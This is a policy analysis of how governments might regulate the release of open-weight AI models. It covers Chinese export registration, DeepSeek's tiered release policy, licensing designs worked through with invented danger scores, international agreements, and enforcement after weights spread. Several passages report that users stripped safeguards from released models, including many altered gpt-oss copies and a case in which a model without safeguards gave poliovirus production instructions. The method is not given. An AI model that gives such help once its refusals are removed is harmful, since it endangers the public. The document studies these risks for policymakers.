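Registration has not stopped open releases. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered several recent and planned models for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Yicai's *MINIMAX* (2026). ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用* quotes a state-media account that reported the same of MiniMax and DeepSeek less than a week after the announcement. State media have an interest in making the system look painless, but MiniMax's own notice supports the account.

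The proposal may still have changed what companies publish. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive cyber abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it in November. Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights.

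The timing suggests that the draft had some influence, but the companies had other reasons to be cautious. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it released GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. A company can also keep a flagship model closed to earn more from it. If the draft led developers to remove dangerous abilities before release, it has done more for safety than the automatic licence alone would.

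DeepSeek has gone further with its own policy. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) describes three tiers, which the company applies separately to cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. DeepSeek can release a model that is weaker than the strongest existing open-weight model in a given risk area. A model that matches or exceeds it needs further analysis, mitigation and approval. If a model reaches the global frontier, DeepSeek will not publish the weights without documented evidence that the model is safely below the company's red lines.

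This policy treats open weights more strictly than anything the Chinese government has proposed. DeepSeek assesses hosted services separately and tests candidates for open release without its hosted service's safeguards. That is the right starting point, although a thorough test would also remove the refusals trained into the model. The lowest tier is open to the ratchet objection, because each new open release by any company raises the level below which DeepSeek can publish without extra checks. The red lines in the highest tier could limit this rise if they stay fixed. The whole policy depends on DeepSeek, which can change it or judge its own evidence generously.

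### The rules compared

| Measure | Duties of an open-weight model compared with an equally capable closed one | Main reason | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 | Same reporting duties, with a separate inquiry into open weights | Uncertain risks and benefits | Rescinded in January 2025 |
| NTIA report, 2024 | No restriction, but monitoring | Too little evidence either way | Advice only |
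| California SB 1047, 2024 | Same on paper, harder to meet for dangerous models | Prevention of critical harms, including from altered copies | Vetoed |
| US AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Lighter: no export licence for published weights | Benefits judged greater than risks at the time | Rescinded in May 2025 |
| California SB 53, 2025 | Same disclosure duties, except that protection of weights ends on release | Transparency from large developers | In force |
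| New York RAISE Act | Apparently the same | Transparency from large developers | In force from January 2027 |
| US voluntary testing, 2026 | Initially left out | Not published | Change reported in August but apparently not announced |
| American AI Security Act, 2026 | No special rule reported; harder to meet if duties are equal | National security | In House committees |
| Open-Source AI Leadership Act, 2026 | No change reported | Competition with China | In Congress |
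| Chinese three-level scheme, 2026 | Heavier for the most capable models | Control of advanced technology | Unofficial, with no published government text |
| Chinese export registration, October 2026 | Registration for open releases, none for ordinary online access | Information about technology transfers | In force |
| Chinese export licences, October 2026 | Automatic licence for a first open release, none for ordinary online access | Security combined with support for open source | Proposed |

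## Writing weight release into a licensing scheme

Under a licensing scheme, a developer needs a government's permission before it does something risky, which for advanced AI could be training a model, offering it as a service or publishing its weights. In *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues propose requiring a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, much as a drug company needs approval before it sells a drug. They also consider requiring a licence to develop one, because weights can leak or be stolen before launch. They would reserve licences for the highest-risk models, and thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be too burdensome.

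A legislator who sets up such a scheme could deal with weight release in at least five ways.

| Rule | Trigger | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral rule | The model's ability, however the developer supplies it | Tests of what the model can do | The developer classifies the model, and the regulator can overrule it |
| Lapsing exemption | An open model reaches a set level of compute or ability | A compute estimate or test results | The developer claims the exemption, and the regulator can reject the claim |
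| Stricter limit for open models | A plan to publish the weights | The same tests, with a lower limit for passing | The regulator sets both limits, and the developer applies them |
| Release approval | A plan to publish the weights of a model above a screening level | A modified-model test and an estimate of the harm release would add | The regulator, before publication |
| Staged release | A plan to widen access, ending in publication | New evidence at each stage | The regulator, at each stage |

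### One model in two forms

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold for systemic risk but below the threshold of 10^26 operations in California's law and China's draft export rule. Testers give the model a danger score proportional to the harm they would expect each month if anyone could use it. The score is 6 with the safeguards on and 30 without them, so the safeguards prevent 80% of the expected harm. The government wants to keep any model that scores above 10 away from the public. All these scores are invented.

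If the company publishes the weights, users can remove the safeguards, and the relevant score is 30. Now imagine a closed twin, an identical model that stays on the company's servers. Its score is 6 as long as the safeguards work and nobody steals the weights. If p is the chance that thieves take the weights and publish them, the expected score is:

6 × (1 − p) + 30 × p

This stays within the limit of 10 only if p is at most one in six. A hosting licence should therefore require good security for the weights.

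### The same tier for open and closed models

A neutral rule sets the tier by capability alone. For example, the law could place a model in the upper tier if it scores above 10 without safeguards, whether or not the developer publishes the weights. Both versions of the example model score 30, so both are in the upper tier.

The outcome depends on the duties in that tier. If developers only have to test their models, write plans and report incidents, both companies can comply, and the public can download a model with three times the acceptable score. If developers have to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, only the hosted model passes. An article in Tech Policy Press argues for the second kind of rule, under which developers would have to reduce foreseeable risks to acceptable levels whatever "separate business decision" they make about releasing the weights. Anthropic's proposal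 for mandatory testing is also neutral between open and closed models.

The rule fails if its wording bases the tier on a test with the safeguards on, because both versions then score 6 and neither enters the upper tier. The drafters therefore need to specify that testers remove the safeguards to set the tier, and that the developer must then show acceptable risk in the form users will receive.

A licensing rule that treats open and closed models alike can fail to cover a later weight release if it requires an assessment only when a model is new or altered. The regulator could punish the developer for creating an unacceptable risk, but the weights would already be public. The American AI Security Act may also have this gap.

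*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* suggests that courts could hold developers liable for harm they could reasonably have foreseen or avoided. The prospect of a lawsuit would encourage careful testing, but courts act after the harm, and it may be hard to prove that a particular model caused it when a criminal was also involved. The paper therefore treats liability as an addition to regulation, not a replacement for it.

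### An exemption that ends at a threshold

The EU's exemption for open models, which ends at the systemic-risk tier, is the main existing example of an exemption with a cutoff. Anyone drafting one has to choose which duties it lifts and where the cutoff falls.

If the exemption ends at 10^25 operations, the example model is above the limit and has the same duties as its closed twin, as it would under a neutral rule. If the exemption ends at 10^26 and covers safety testing, the open model is exempt from a test that the closed twin must take. The developer of the open version, which has a score of 30, would then have fewer duties than the developer of the closed version, which has a score of 6. This is the reverse of what the risks justify.

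A compute threshold that is right today can also soon become too high. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. On that trend, a developer could match the example model with 10^25 operations after one year and about 3.3 × 10^24 after two. The second model would be just as dangerous as the example but would qualify for an exemption for models below 10^25 operations.

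The drafter could instead end the exemption once a model reaches a certain level of ability in tests. But Anderljung and colleagues point out that under any definition based on dangerous capabilities, someone has to assess a model before anyone knows whether the rules apply to it. The exemption could therefore remove paperwork for an open developer, but it couldn't sensibly remove the first test, because the result determines whether the developer is exempt.

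### A lower danger limit for open release

A legislator could apply stricter rules to every open model by placing it one tier higher than a closed model of equal ability. This rule is easy to draft, but it would burden developers of harmless models. A small translation model with a score of 1 would move up a tier because anyone can download it, even though removing its safeguards would make no difference to public safety.

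A lower danger limit would affect fewer models. The size of the gap between the two limits should depend on how much harm a provider's safeguards prevent. Let L be the highest acceptable score, h the model's score without safeguards, and s the share of harm that the safeguards prevent. A hosted model is acceptable if:

h × (1 − s) ≤ L

So h can be as high as L ÷ (1 − s). Users of an open model can remove its safeguards, so s is zero and the limit is L. In the example, L is 10 and the hosted model's s is 0.8, which gives a limit of 10 for the open model and 50 for the hosted one. Both models score 30, so the open model fails and the hosted one passes.

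This matches the risk only if the provider's safeguards work as well as lawmakers assumed. If the safeguards prevented only half the harm, the correct limit for hosting would be 20. The closed twin would still pass under the fixed limit of 50, although people using it would cause 15 units of harm and the government accepts only 10. A fixed gap therefore favours providers with poor safeguards. The regulator could calculate a separate limit for each provider, but it would have to measure how well each one's safeguards work, and do so again whenever they changed.

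The law can also require better evidence from open developers without changing the limit. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends a more thorough risk assessment when a developer plans to publish a highly capable model, because publication is irreversible. Outside testers should be able to fine-tune the model before release. A higher tier would be a sensible way to require both.

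### Separate permission to publish

Under a release approval rule, a developer with permission to train a model or offer it as a service needs separate permission to publish its weights. A workable clause could bar anyone from making available the files needed to run a model above the screening level until the regulator has approved their publication. The screening level might be 10^25 operations, or any score above 5 when the danger limit is 10. Developers of models at or below that level would only have to notify the regulator.

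The drafters would have to define the weight files carefully, because a developer might publish a compressed copy or release the model in several parts that users can join together. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* recommends detailed standards for which components, and which combinations of them, developers may release. The standards should also let developers publish harmless components, such as documentation or testing software, without asking permission.

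The application would include a modified-model test against an attacker with a stated budget, skill level and amount of time, and an estimate of how soon a comparable open model would exist anyway. The developer could present all this as a safety case, a format the UK AI Security Institute uses, in which an argument links each safety claim to its evidence. Özcan and colleagues want openness to depend on demonstrated safety, which puts the burden of proof on the developer. No test can fully prove safety, so the regulator has to say in advance how strong an attack the model must withstand. Otherwise, it could refuse every application for lack of proof.

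In the example, the regulator would refuse to let the company publish the weights, because the score without safeguards is 30. The closed twin would need only a hosting licence, which it would get with its score of 6.

Two older proposals come close to this rule. Anderljung and colleagues count open-sourcing as one form of wide deployment, so it would come under their general deployment licence. But they would hold back potentially dangerous models until their developers can release them safely, and compare this to keeping a software flaw secret until the affected company has released a fix. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* lists government authorisation for the release of large models among its options, and suggests that regulations could specify when developers may open-source a model. A single deployment licence could have the same effect as a separate approval if it required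 developers to keep the weights private until the regulator agreed to their release.

A drug regulator can withdraw an approval and stop further sales, but a regulator that approves a weight release cannot undo the release. It therefore needs a larger safety margin, and the law has to say what happens if it misses a deadline. Under the American AI Security Act, a developer could generally go ahead if the government missed its deadline. For a weight release, it would be safer to treat a missed deadline as a temporary refusal and let the developer ask a court to order a decision, so that officials could not delay forever.

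Officials may also refuse too often, because everyone will know who approved a release that leads to a disaster, while the universities and small firms that would have used a harmless model may never know what they lost. Refusals should therefore expire. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* argues that some models are too risky to publish "at least initially" and may become safe as defences improve. A developer could be allowed to reapply after six months, or sooner if someone else publishes a similar model.

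Established companies could also use the approval process against competitors. Anderljung and colleagues, who include employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, concede that licences could concentrate power in the companies that get them. They also warn that regulators who depend on industry for expertise may come to favour it. They suggest precautions such as independent experts, regular rotation of officials and a waiting period before officials can work for companies they regulated. These would help, but outsiders would have a better chance of spotting favouritism if the regulator published its test methods and its reasons for refusing licences.

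### Release in stages

A staged rule lets a model reach more people as evidence about it accumulates. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes how Thinking Machines, the company behind the open-weight Inkling models, would do this. A limited group first uses the model through a hosted service, so that defenders can find and fix weaknesses in their systems. Vetted defenders can fine-tune the model on the company's machines, and vetted researchers can examine its internal workings. The public then gets monitored access, and the company releases the weights last, if at all. At each stage, the company would choose the most open option that the evidence supports.

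Thinking Machines argues that hosted fine-tuning provides most of the benefits of open weights. It sells such a service, called Tinker, so it has a commercial interest in this stage.

A legislator could not copy this plan into law as it stands, because Thinking Machines acknowledges that it has not settled what evidence justifies moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether society is ready. To decide whether to release Inkling, it ran its own evaluations, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned versions that would comply with harmful requests. It concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models, which is a marginal comparison and so has the ratchet problem.

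Vetting can happen before the weights are public. Özcan and colleagues suggest giving credentialed researchers access to powerful models through programmes like dbGaP and the UK Biobank, which share sensitive medical data with approved users. But one dishonest or careless recipient can make the weights public. Anderljung and colleagues recount that Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model in February 2023, and that within a week people had posted them on several websites.

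The law could therefore limit how many people receive the weights. Suppose each approved laboratory has a 1% chance of leaking the example model. With ten laboratories, the chance of at least one leak is about 10%, and the expected score from leaks is about 0.1 × 30 = 3. With fifty laboratories, the chance rises to about 40% and the expected score to 12, which is above the limit. LLaMA's leak suggests that 1% may be too low unless the vetting is strict. When more people need access, the developer can let them work with the model on the developer's machines without giving them a copy.

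The other kind of staged release uses a delay. For models with no known severe risk but a lot of uncertainty, Anderljung and colleagues suggest restricting the transfer of weights to high-risk recipients and monitoring the model for a period such as 12 months. If no clear evidence of severe risk appears, the regulator could lift the restrictions. But an open model usually catches up with the best closed ones in four to seven months. After a year, comparable weights would often already be available, so publishing the model's weights would do little harm and bring little benefit.

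A delay that ends automatically also gives no protection. After 12 months, the example model would still score 30 without safeguards, and it would be safer to publish only if defences had improved in the meantime. The regulator should therefore repeat the test when the delay ends and refuse publication if the result is still above the limit.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes protection from antitrust law for American laboratories that commit to releasing capable open-weight versions of their models on a predictable schedule, once the models pass independent risk evaluations. Antitrust law restricts cooperation between competitors, and the laboratories want protection so that they can work together against security threats and the copying of their models. Their lawyers' caution is a real obstacle, according to an article in Just Security, and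 it got worse in late 2024, when American authorities withdrew guidance dating from 2000.

This trade would mainly increase the number of American open models. It would not by itself stop a laboratory from publishing a dangerous model, because the laboratory could decline the antitrust protection. For laboratories that took part, the incentives would depend on what happens when a model fails its evaluation. If a laboratory lost its protection, it would have a reason to press for an easy test. If it kept the protection regardless, it could submit models that were bound to fail and never publish anything. The Manhattan Institute itself expects only a narrow range of models to be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish, and no threat to the companies' intellectual property.

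A laboratory that cannot safely publish its full model could release a smaller one. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier laboratories to publish small "analog" versions of their large models, and claims that safety methods developed on small models work well on frontier models. The analogs would give researchers something to study when a regulator refuses a full release, but they would not help a hospital that needs the larger model's abilities. Testers would also still have to examine the large model itself to find out how dangerous it is.

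### How the rules treat the two versions

| Rule | Open model, score 30 | Closed twin, score 6 | Does the difference match the risk? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral, with testing and reporting duties only | Can be published | Can be hosted | No, because there is no difference |
| Neutral, with a duty to reach acceptable risk | Cannot be published | Can be hosted | Yes |
| Exemption from testing that ends at 10^25 operations | Same as under the neutral rule | Same as under the neutral rule | Depends on the duties |
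| Exemption from testing that ends at 10^26 operations | Can be published without a test | Must pass a test | No, the stricter duty is on the safer version |
| Lower danger limit for open release | Cannot be published | Can be hosted | Yes, if safeguards work as well as the law assumes |
| Release approval | Approval refused | Needs only a hosting licence | Yes |
| Staged release with a test at each stage | Stays hosted or goes to a few vetted users | Can be hosted | Yes, unless the weights leak |
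| Staged release after a fixed delay | Published when the delay ends | Can be hosted | Only until the delay ends |

Several rules lead to the right result for this model, but they act at different times. A neutral duty to reach acceptable risk relies on the developer to hold the model back and penalizes it later if it doesn't. A release approval requirement stops the developer before it publishes the weights. The neutral duty is cheaper and probably good enough when the danger is small, but it is a poor choice for a model far above the limit because a fine can't recover published weights.

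The same company might build a weaker model that scores 4 without safeguards. Every version would be below the limit, so there would be no safety reason to treat open and closed versions differently. A rule that moved all open models up a tier would still treat them differently, while a release approval requirement with a screening level of 5 would not apply. The case for special treatment therefore covers only models that are acceptable with safeguards and dangerous without them. If a model is too dangerous even with safeguards, the government should keep both versions from the public.

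### Why one permissive country is enough

All these rules assume that one government controls whether the weights become public. In an international scheme, any member could approve a release, and people in every other country could then download the model.

A country that approves a release may gain from it while the harm spreads everywhere. Suppose a release brings 10 units of benefit to the developer's home country and none to anyone else, and causes 100 units of harm spread evenly over 20 countries, including the home country. The home country suffers 5 units of harm and so gains 5 overall, but the 20 countries together lose 90. This is a free-rider problem, and it gives the home country a reason to approve the release even if its officials measured the harm correctly. If people elsewhere also gained from the open model, the total benefit could exceed the harm, and a good common rule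 would then allow the release.

The risk from honest mistakes also grows with the number of countries that can approve a model. If each of ten countries has a 5% chance of wrongly approving a particular dangerous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one approves it is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The risk would be higher if developers could choose where to apply, because they would go to the country with the weakest test.

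Hosted services don't create the same difficulty, because if one member licenses a dangerous service, the others can block it or threaten to exclude its provider from their markets. Anderljung and colleagues worry that strict rules could drive AI companies abroad, and they suggest regulating the models that people in a country can use, wherever the developer is based. Companies often accept foreign rules to keep customers in a large market. This pressure is much weaker against an open release, since a developer that earns nothing from foreign downloads loses little if a country prohibits them.

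### A common release rule and early notice

Members of a licensing scheme need the same limit for open release, even if their other AI laws differ. Özcan and colleagues describe how, in 2025, Anthropic warned of a potentially high risk that its closed model Claude Opus 4 could help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DeepSeek openly released a version of R1 that scored higher than Opus 4 on combined benchmarks. Those benchmarks measure general ability, so they don't show that R1 was equally dangerous. But without a shared test, nobody could tell whether the two companies had judged the same risk differently.

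Members that share a limit also need to decide together whether a model falls within it, because a lenient member could otherwise interpret the limit generously. They could require two of three independent institutes to approve each release above the screening level. If each institute wrongly approved a dangerous model 5% of the time, and their errors were independent, at least two would wrongly approve it about 0.7% of the time. The real figure would be higher, because institutes that use similar tests tend to miss the same things. Giving every member a veto would be safer still, but a country could then block a foreign competitor's harmless model for commercial reasons.

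Some of the institutions already exist. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* describes a network through which the United States and nine other governments, including Britain, share methods for evaluating AI. It proposes extending the network to permanent joint assessments. Özcan and colleagues caution that national institutes have different priorities, with Britain's focused on frontier safety and Singapore's more on how people apply AI. An agreement would have to fund at least a few institutes to run the same tests.

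A release clause could require members to tell each other about a planned weight release 60 days ahead and give the institutes access to the model without its safeguards, so that they have time to test it. The institutes could run the tests on the developer's own machines, so that a rival government would not receive the weights. China's proposed automatic export licence could supply part of this notice if its ministry passed the information on to other members.

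The notice period also needs a deadline for sharing results. According to a Just Security article by someone who worked on AI diplomacy at the State Department, the American institute CAISI tested DeepSeek's R1 within a week of its release, but the findings stayed inside the government for months because officials could not decide what to do with them. If the institutes find that a model exceeds the limit, the agreement should automatically suspend the release until the members decide, because the developer's government could ignore a warning.

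### Treaties that cap training

Some draft treaties would act earlier, by limiting which models anyone may train. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023) proposes a ban on developing AI systems with more than an agreed amount of compute. The paper's abstract also lists emergency plans, whistleblower protections and talks on an agency to enforce the treaty, but it does not mention publishing weights.

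Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute set out a more detailed agreement for preventing AI that far exceeds human abilities. It would prohibit training above 10^24 operations, require approval and monitoring between 10^22 and 10^24, and require no approval below that. The example model used 30 times the 10^24 limit, so neither the open version nor its closed twin could be trained. The cap would remove the release question for future models above 10^24 by preventing anyone from training them, but it would also prevent all the benefits they could bring. Even OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which took an estimated 5 × 10^24 operations to train, would be prohibited if a company tried to train it again.

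Models below the cap, and models people have already downloaded, would still need a release rule. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, the longest attack to restore a model's missing knowledge took about 34 chip-hours. Even at 10^15 operations a second, a generous figure for a single chip, that is about 1.2 × 10^20 operations, far below the level at which the agreement requires approval. The attack used only two chips, and Scher and colleagues would allow up to 16 high-end chips outside monitored facilities. A limit on large training runs therefore cannot control how people alter existing weights. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is dangerous to run, governments have to control its use as well as its training, which would require more invasive measures.

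### Releases from outside the agreement

A country outside the agreement can publish a model that every member would refuse to license. China's absence would matter most, because it is the largest source of open models. The Manhattan Institute cites figures showing that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. Scher and colleagues therefore want the United States and China to lead their coalition together. They estimate that if only the United States stopped development, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, the next developer might need a couple of years.

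Members could try to influence non-members by restricting their supply of chips. Scher and colleagues propose that members deny AI chips and chipmaking equipment to countries that don't join, then impose sanctions and, if necessary, take stronger action to disrupt dangerous projects. Just Security's article also recommends tighter export controls, but to weaken China's AI developers. Pursuing that aim while asking China to help lead an agreement would be difficult. Chips may also get past the controls. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House's science and technology office, has claimed that Moonshot obtained advanced chips both directly and through computing clusters in Thailand.

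Another response, favored by the Manhattan Institute, is to release American models regularly so that developers depend less on Chinese ones. This would address the worry about whose models become standard, and it could reduce the risk of hidden flaws or political bias in software that businesses use. It would do little about a dangerous model that is already public, because an attacker could still download it.

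Once an outsider has published a model above the limit, the members have to decide whether their own developers may match it. If they refuse, their companies lose business and they prevent little additional harm. If they always agree, the most permissive outsider sets the limit for everyone. A compromise would let a member's developer publish a model that is no more dangerous than the outsider's in any tested field, while the original limit would still apply to anything more dangerous. Before any member could use this exception, the institutes would have to test the outsider's model as they test their own applicants' models, with the safeguards removed.

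## Enforcing a decision once weights have been copied

A regulator can move a published model to a higher tier, but that doesn't affect copies people already have. Suppose researchers find in June that a model released in March can help people attack hospitals. If the regulator can enforce orders against the developer, it can order the developer to take down the files, warn users and hold back the next version. Even an EU recall under Article 93 wouldn't retrieve the existing copies, though. A developer abroad may ignore the order. The regulator then has to work through the companies that store the files, rent out computers or build the model into products. It can also change what the government buys, or use export law.

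| Point of control | What it reaches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The developer, before release | Every copy, unless someone steals the weights | Developers in other countries |
| Model-hosting sites | People looking for an easy download | Existing copies, foreign sites and private sharing |
| Cloud providers | People without enough hardware of their own | Private machines, foreign clouds and very small models |
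| Commercial deployers | Products from companies that obey the law | Criminals and private users |
| Government purchasing | Agencies and their suppliers | Everyone else |
| Export law | Chips, large computing services and dealings with named companies | Files that are already public, and misuse at home |

### Download sites, clouds and companies that use the model

Most people find open models on a few well-known sites. Hugging Face is an American company, so an American order could make it remove a model quickly. The order would not bind ModelScope, a similar site run by the Chinese company Alibaba, and it would not stop anyone from passing on a copy privately.

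Altered versions make removal harder. A site can recognise an exact copy by its hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single weight changes the hash, so a fine-tuned version would pass undetected. The site could compare the weights themselves, because light fine-tuning leaves most of them close to the original, but it would have to do this for every upload. People published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, so an order that named only OpenAI's original file would have left the most worrying copies online.

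Cloud companies matter most for large models, because few people own the 64 or more chips that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3. A company that sells access to K3 by name knows what it is running and can stop. According to National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models*, Chinese models, most of them open-weight, accounted for roughly 61% of the text that the marketplace OpenRouter processed in mid-2026. A lot of ordinary use therefore passes through companies that a government can find. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026), which opposes export controls on AI, argues that firms providing access to models are often in the best position to act.

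A company that rents out bare machines usually doesn't know which model a customer has loaded. It could check customers' identities, but a criminal with a plausible company name might pass. To find a banned model, it would have to inspect what customers run, and many customers pay for privacy. The Manhattan Institute points out that any company with servers can host public weights, so a customer Amazon turns away can try a smaller firm or one abroad.

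This control does not work for small models. K3's package uses slightly more than half a byte per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model stored the same way would need about 4.5 gigabytes and could run on an ordinary laptop. Such a model is much less capable than K3 today. But if the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling, models with dangerous abilities will run on smaller machines, and cloud companies will have less control over who uses them.

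Businesses that build the model into products are easier to regulate, since they have customers, offices and lawyers. A ban aimed at them still needs careful definitions. The Atlantic Council's *Why banning open-source AI is a bad idea* asks how a ban on Chinese models would treat an American company that runs one on its own servers, a version that an American startup has improved, or a derivative hosted in Europe. Legislators would have to answer these questions for a banned model from any country.

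### Whether a ban is worth having if people can evade it

MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that governments should ban models that fail safety tests, including open-weight ones. He calls a ban on all open models a terrible idea, but thinks mandatory tests would be ineffective if developers could keep distributing models that failed.

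Some critics say that testing open models is pointless because users can remove the safeguards. MacCarthy gives an example that supports them. Andrew Yoon, of the non-profit CivAI, told a Chinese open model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus in a laboratory. The model gave him instructions, though MacCarthy doesn't report whether they would have worked. MacCarthy replies to the critics that people can strip closed models of their safeguards too. A better reply is that a modified-model test doesn't rely on the safeguards.

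One objection to the ban is that it would bind only people who obey the law. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng as saying that published weights spread around the world in minutes. On this view, legitimate American companies and researchers would lose access to the model, while bad actors abroad would still download it. Mishcon de Reya likewise expects sophisticated actors to get advanced capabilities despite restrictions on access.

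MacCarthy answers that people also evade laws on guns, copyright and child sexual abuse images, and governments enforce those laws anyway. He argues that a bad actor would need a site like Hugging Face or a large cloud company, both of which an American ban can reach. If they refused to carry a model, it would end up on the dark web, the hidden part of the internet where people trade stolen credit cards, and ordinary users would mostly stay away.

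The comparison with guns is weak because someone has to make and move every gun, whereas copying a file costs almost nothing. The comparisons with copyright and abuse images are closer, since those laws also cover files and rely on websites to remove them. MacCarthy is too confident that attackers need a large platform. His argument is stronger for K3, which needs 64 chips to run, than for a model that fits on a laptop.

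The two sides disagree mainly about who would give up. Take the licensing example again, in which a model scores 30 without safeguards and the government accepts at most 10. Let q be the share of the expected harm that would come from people who give up once the model leaves mainstream sites and clouds. After a ban, the remaining score is:

30 × (1 − q)

This falls to 10 only if q is at least two-thirds. Here q is the share of harm prevented, not the share of attackers who give up. If nine out of ten would-be attackers gave up but the tenth caused half the harm, q would be one half and the remaining score would be 15. Peng's argument is therefore strongest for dangers from governments and professional criminals, who can run their own machines, while MacCarthy's is strongest for dangers from large numbers of people with little skill or patience.

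A ban that leaves a score of 15 still halves the harm, so it can be worth having if its drawbacks are small. The Atlantic Council cites a survey of founders in the network of the startup investor Y Combinator, in which nearly half of respondents used open-weight models to power their products. Banning open models in general would hurt those founders badly. Banning one model that failed its tests would hurt them much less, because most of them could switch to another. As Peng rightly says, the ban would not make the model disappear, but MacCarthy's case doesn't depend on its disappearing.

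MacCarthy identifies facilities, companies and customers outside American jurisdiction as the main gap, and he wants the United States and China to cooperate on dangerous models. He thinks the United States would have more influence if it required every model, open or closed, to pass safety tests before entering the American market. That might sway developers with American customers, but those that give their weights away and sell nothing in the United States have less to lose.

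### What government purchasing can achieve

In November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the House, Andrew Garbarino of Homeland Security and John Moolenaar of the select committee on China, published a report on Chinese AI models. Yeni Şafak reports that it makes 12 recommendations. The lawmakers want to keep Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, and to remove them from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want to stop recipients of federal cybersecurity grants from spending the money on Chinese models. An order from the Department of Homeland Security already bars DeepSeek's technology from civilian agencies' systems.

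The committees had spent seven months examining how American companies use these models. Airbnb had put Alibaba's models into its customer support, and DoorDash had approved several Chinese model families. Anysphere had built the flagship model of its programming tool Cursor on a base model from Moonshot. The report did not establish that any of this had led to a cyberattack or a leak of sensitive information.

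The China FIREWALL Act would write part of this policy into law. Democrat Josh Gottheimer, who also sponsored the American AI Security Act, introduced it on 1 October with New York Republican Nick LaLota. According to MeriTalk, it would bar Chinese-developed open-weight models from government devices and stop agencies from buying software that relies on them. The bill has gone to the House Oversight and Government Reform Committee. Congress has not enacted it or the report's recommendations.

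These measures address dependence and supply risk. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) compares China's strategy to that of the telecoms company Huawei: give the weights away, sell products around them and profit from customers' dependence. An agency that avoided Chinese models would be safer from that dependence and from any hidden flaw that its security tests had missed. The committees' proposed "AI bill of materials", a list of the models and components inside a product, would help buyers identify a Moonshot model in a product sold under an American brand name.

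Purchasing rules do almost nothing to prevent misuse by outsiders. Someone who wants to attack a water company can download the same weights whether or not the government buys software based on them. The committees also propose that the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, coordinate reports of AI-related incidents and that an independent board investigate serious ones. Both measures could help officials learn how attackers use a model, but wouldn't remove the model from attackers' computers.

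The FIREWALL Act also classifies models by origin instead of danger. As MeriTalk describes it, the act would exclude a small Chinese translation model but not affect an American open model with strong hacking abilities. That makes sense if the aim is to avoid depending on China, but as a safety tier it would misclassify both models.

### Where export controls still work

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work after publication, but "only at the right chokepoints". A chokepoint is a place where something scarce has to pass through a few parties. Model weights stop being scarce as soon as anyone can copy them. American export rules also generally exclude technology already freely available to the public, and the short-lived rule of January 2025 exempted published weights too. The computers that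 train and run large models are still scarce, so they are a better place to look for chokepoints.

The Commerce Department tightened control over those computers in November. Its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule aimed at Chinese companies that rent American chips in other countries' data centres. The rule also formally removes the 2025 control on exporting the weights of closed models, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows that its chips will give companies from China or certain other restricted countries remote access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" in one data centre or a linked group, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Suppliers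 also have to ask whether a foreign data centre has such customers.

That unit multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each value it processes. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. If each one did 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a company just under the threshold would need more than a year to train a model with 10^25 operations. The rule could therefore slow down the next leading Chinese model. Running an existing model takes far less computing power. K3 can run on 64 H100s, which total about 1 million units, a twelfth of the threshold. A Chinese company could rent that much abroad without triggering the rule, unless the data centre's other customers from the restricted countries pushed the total over the threshold.

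The government can also put a developer on the Entity List, which requires suppliers to get a licence before sending it American technology. Writing in July in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, Uren (2026) expected the government to list some Chinese companies to protect investment in American frontier models. Being listed could make it harder for a company to build its next model, but the weights it had already published would remain available.

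Officials have less secure legal authority over services than over chips. The June order against Fable 5 treated access to a hosted model as an export, a claim that Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls "novel". A Harvard Law Review blog essay treats as unsettled whether a company exports anything when it answers a prompt from abroad. The government might use the same theory to stop American hosts from serving a dangerous open model to foreigners, but the hosts could argue that those foreigners can download the model anyway.

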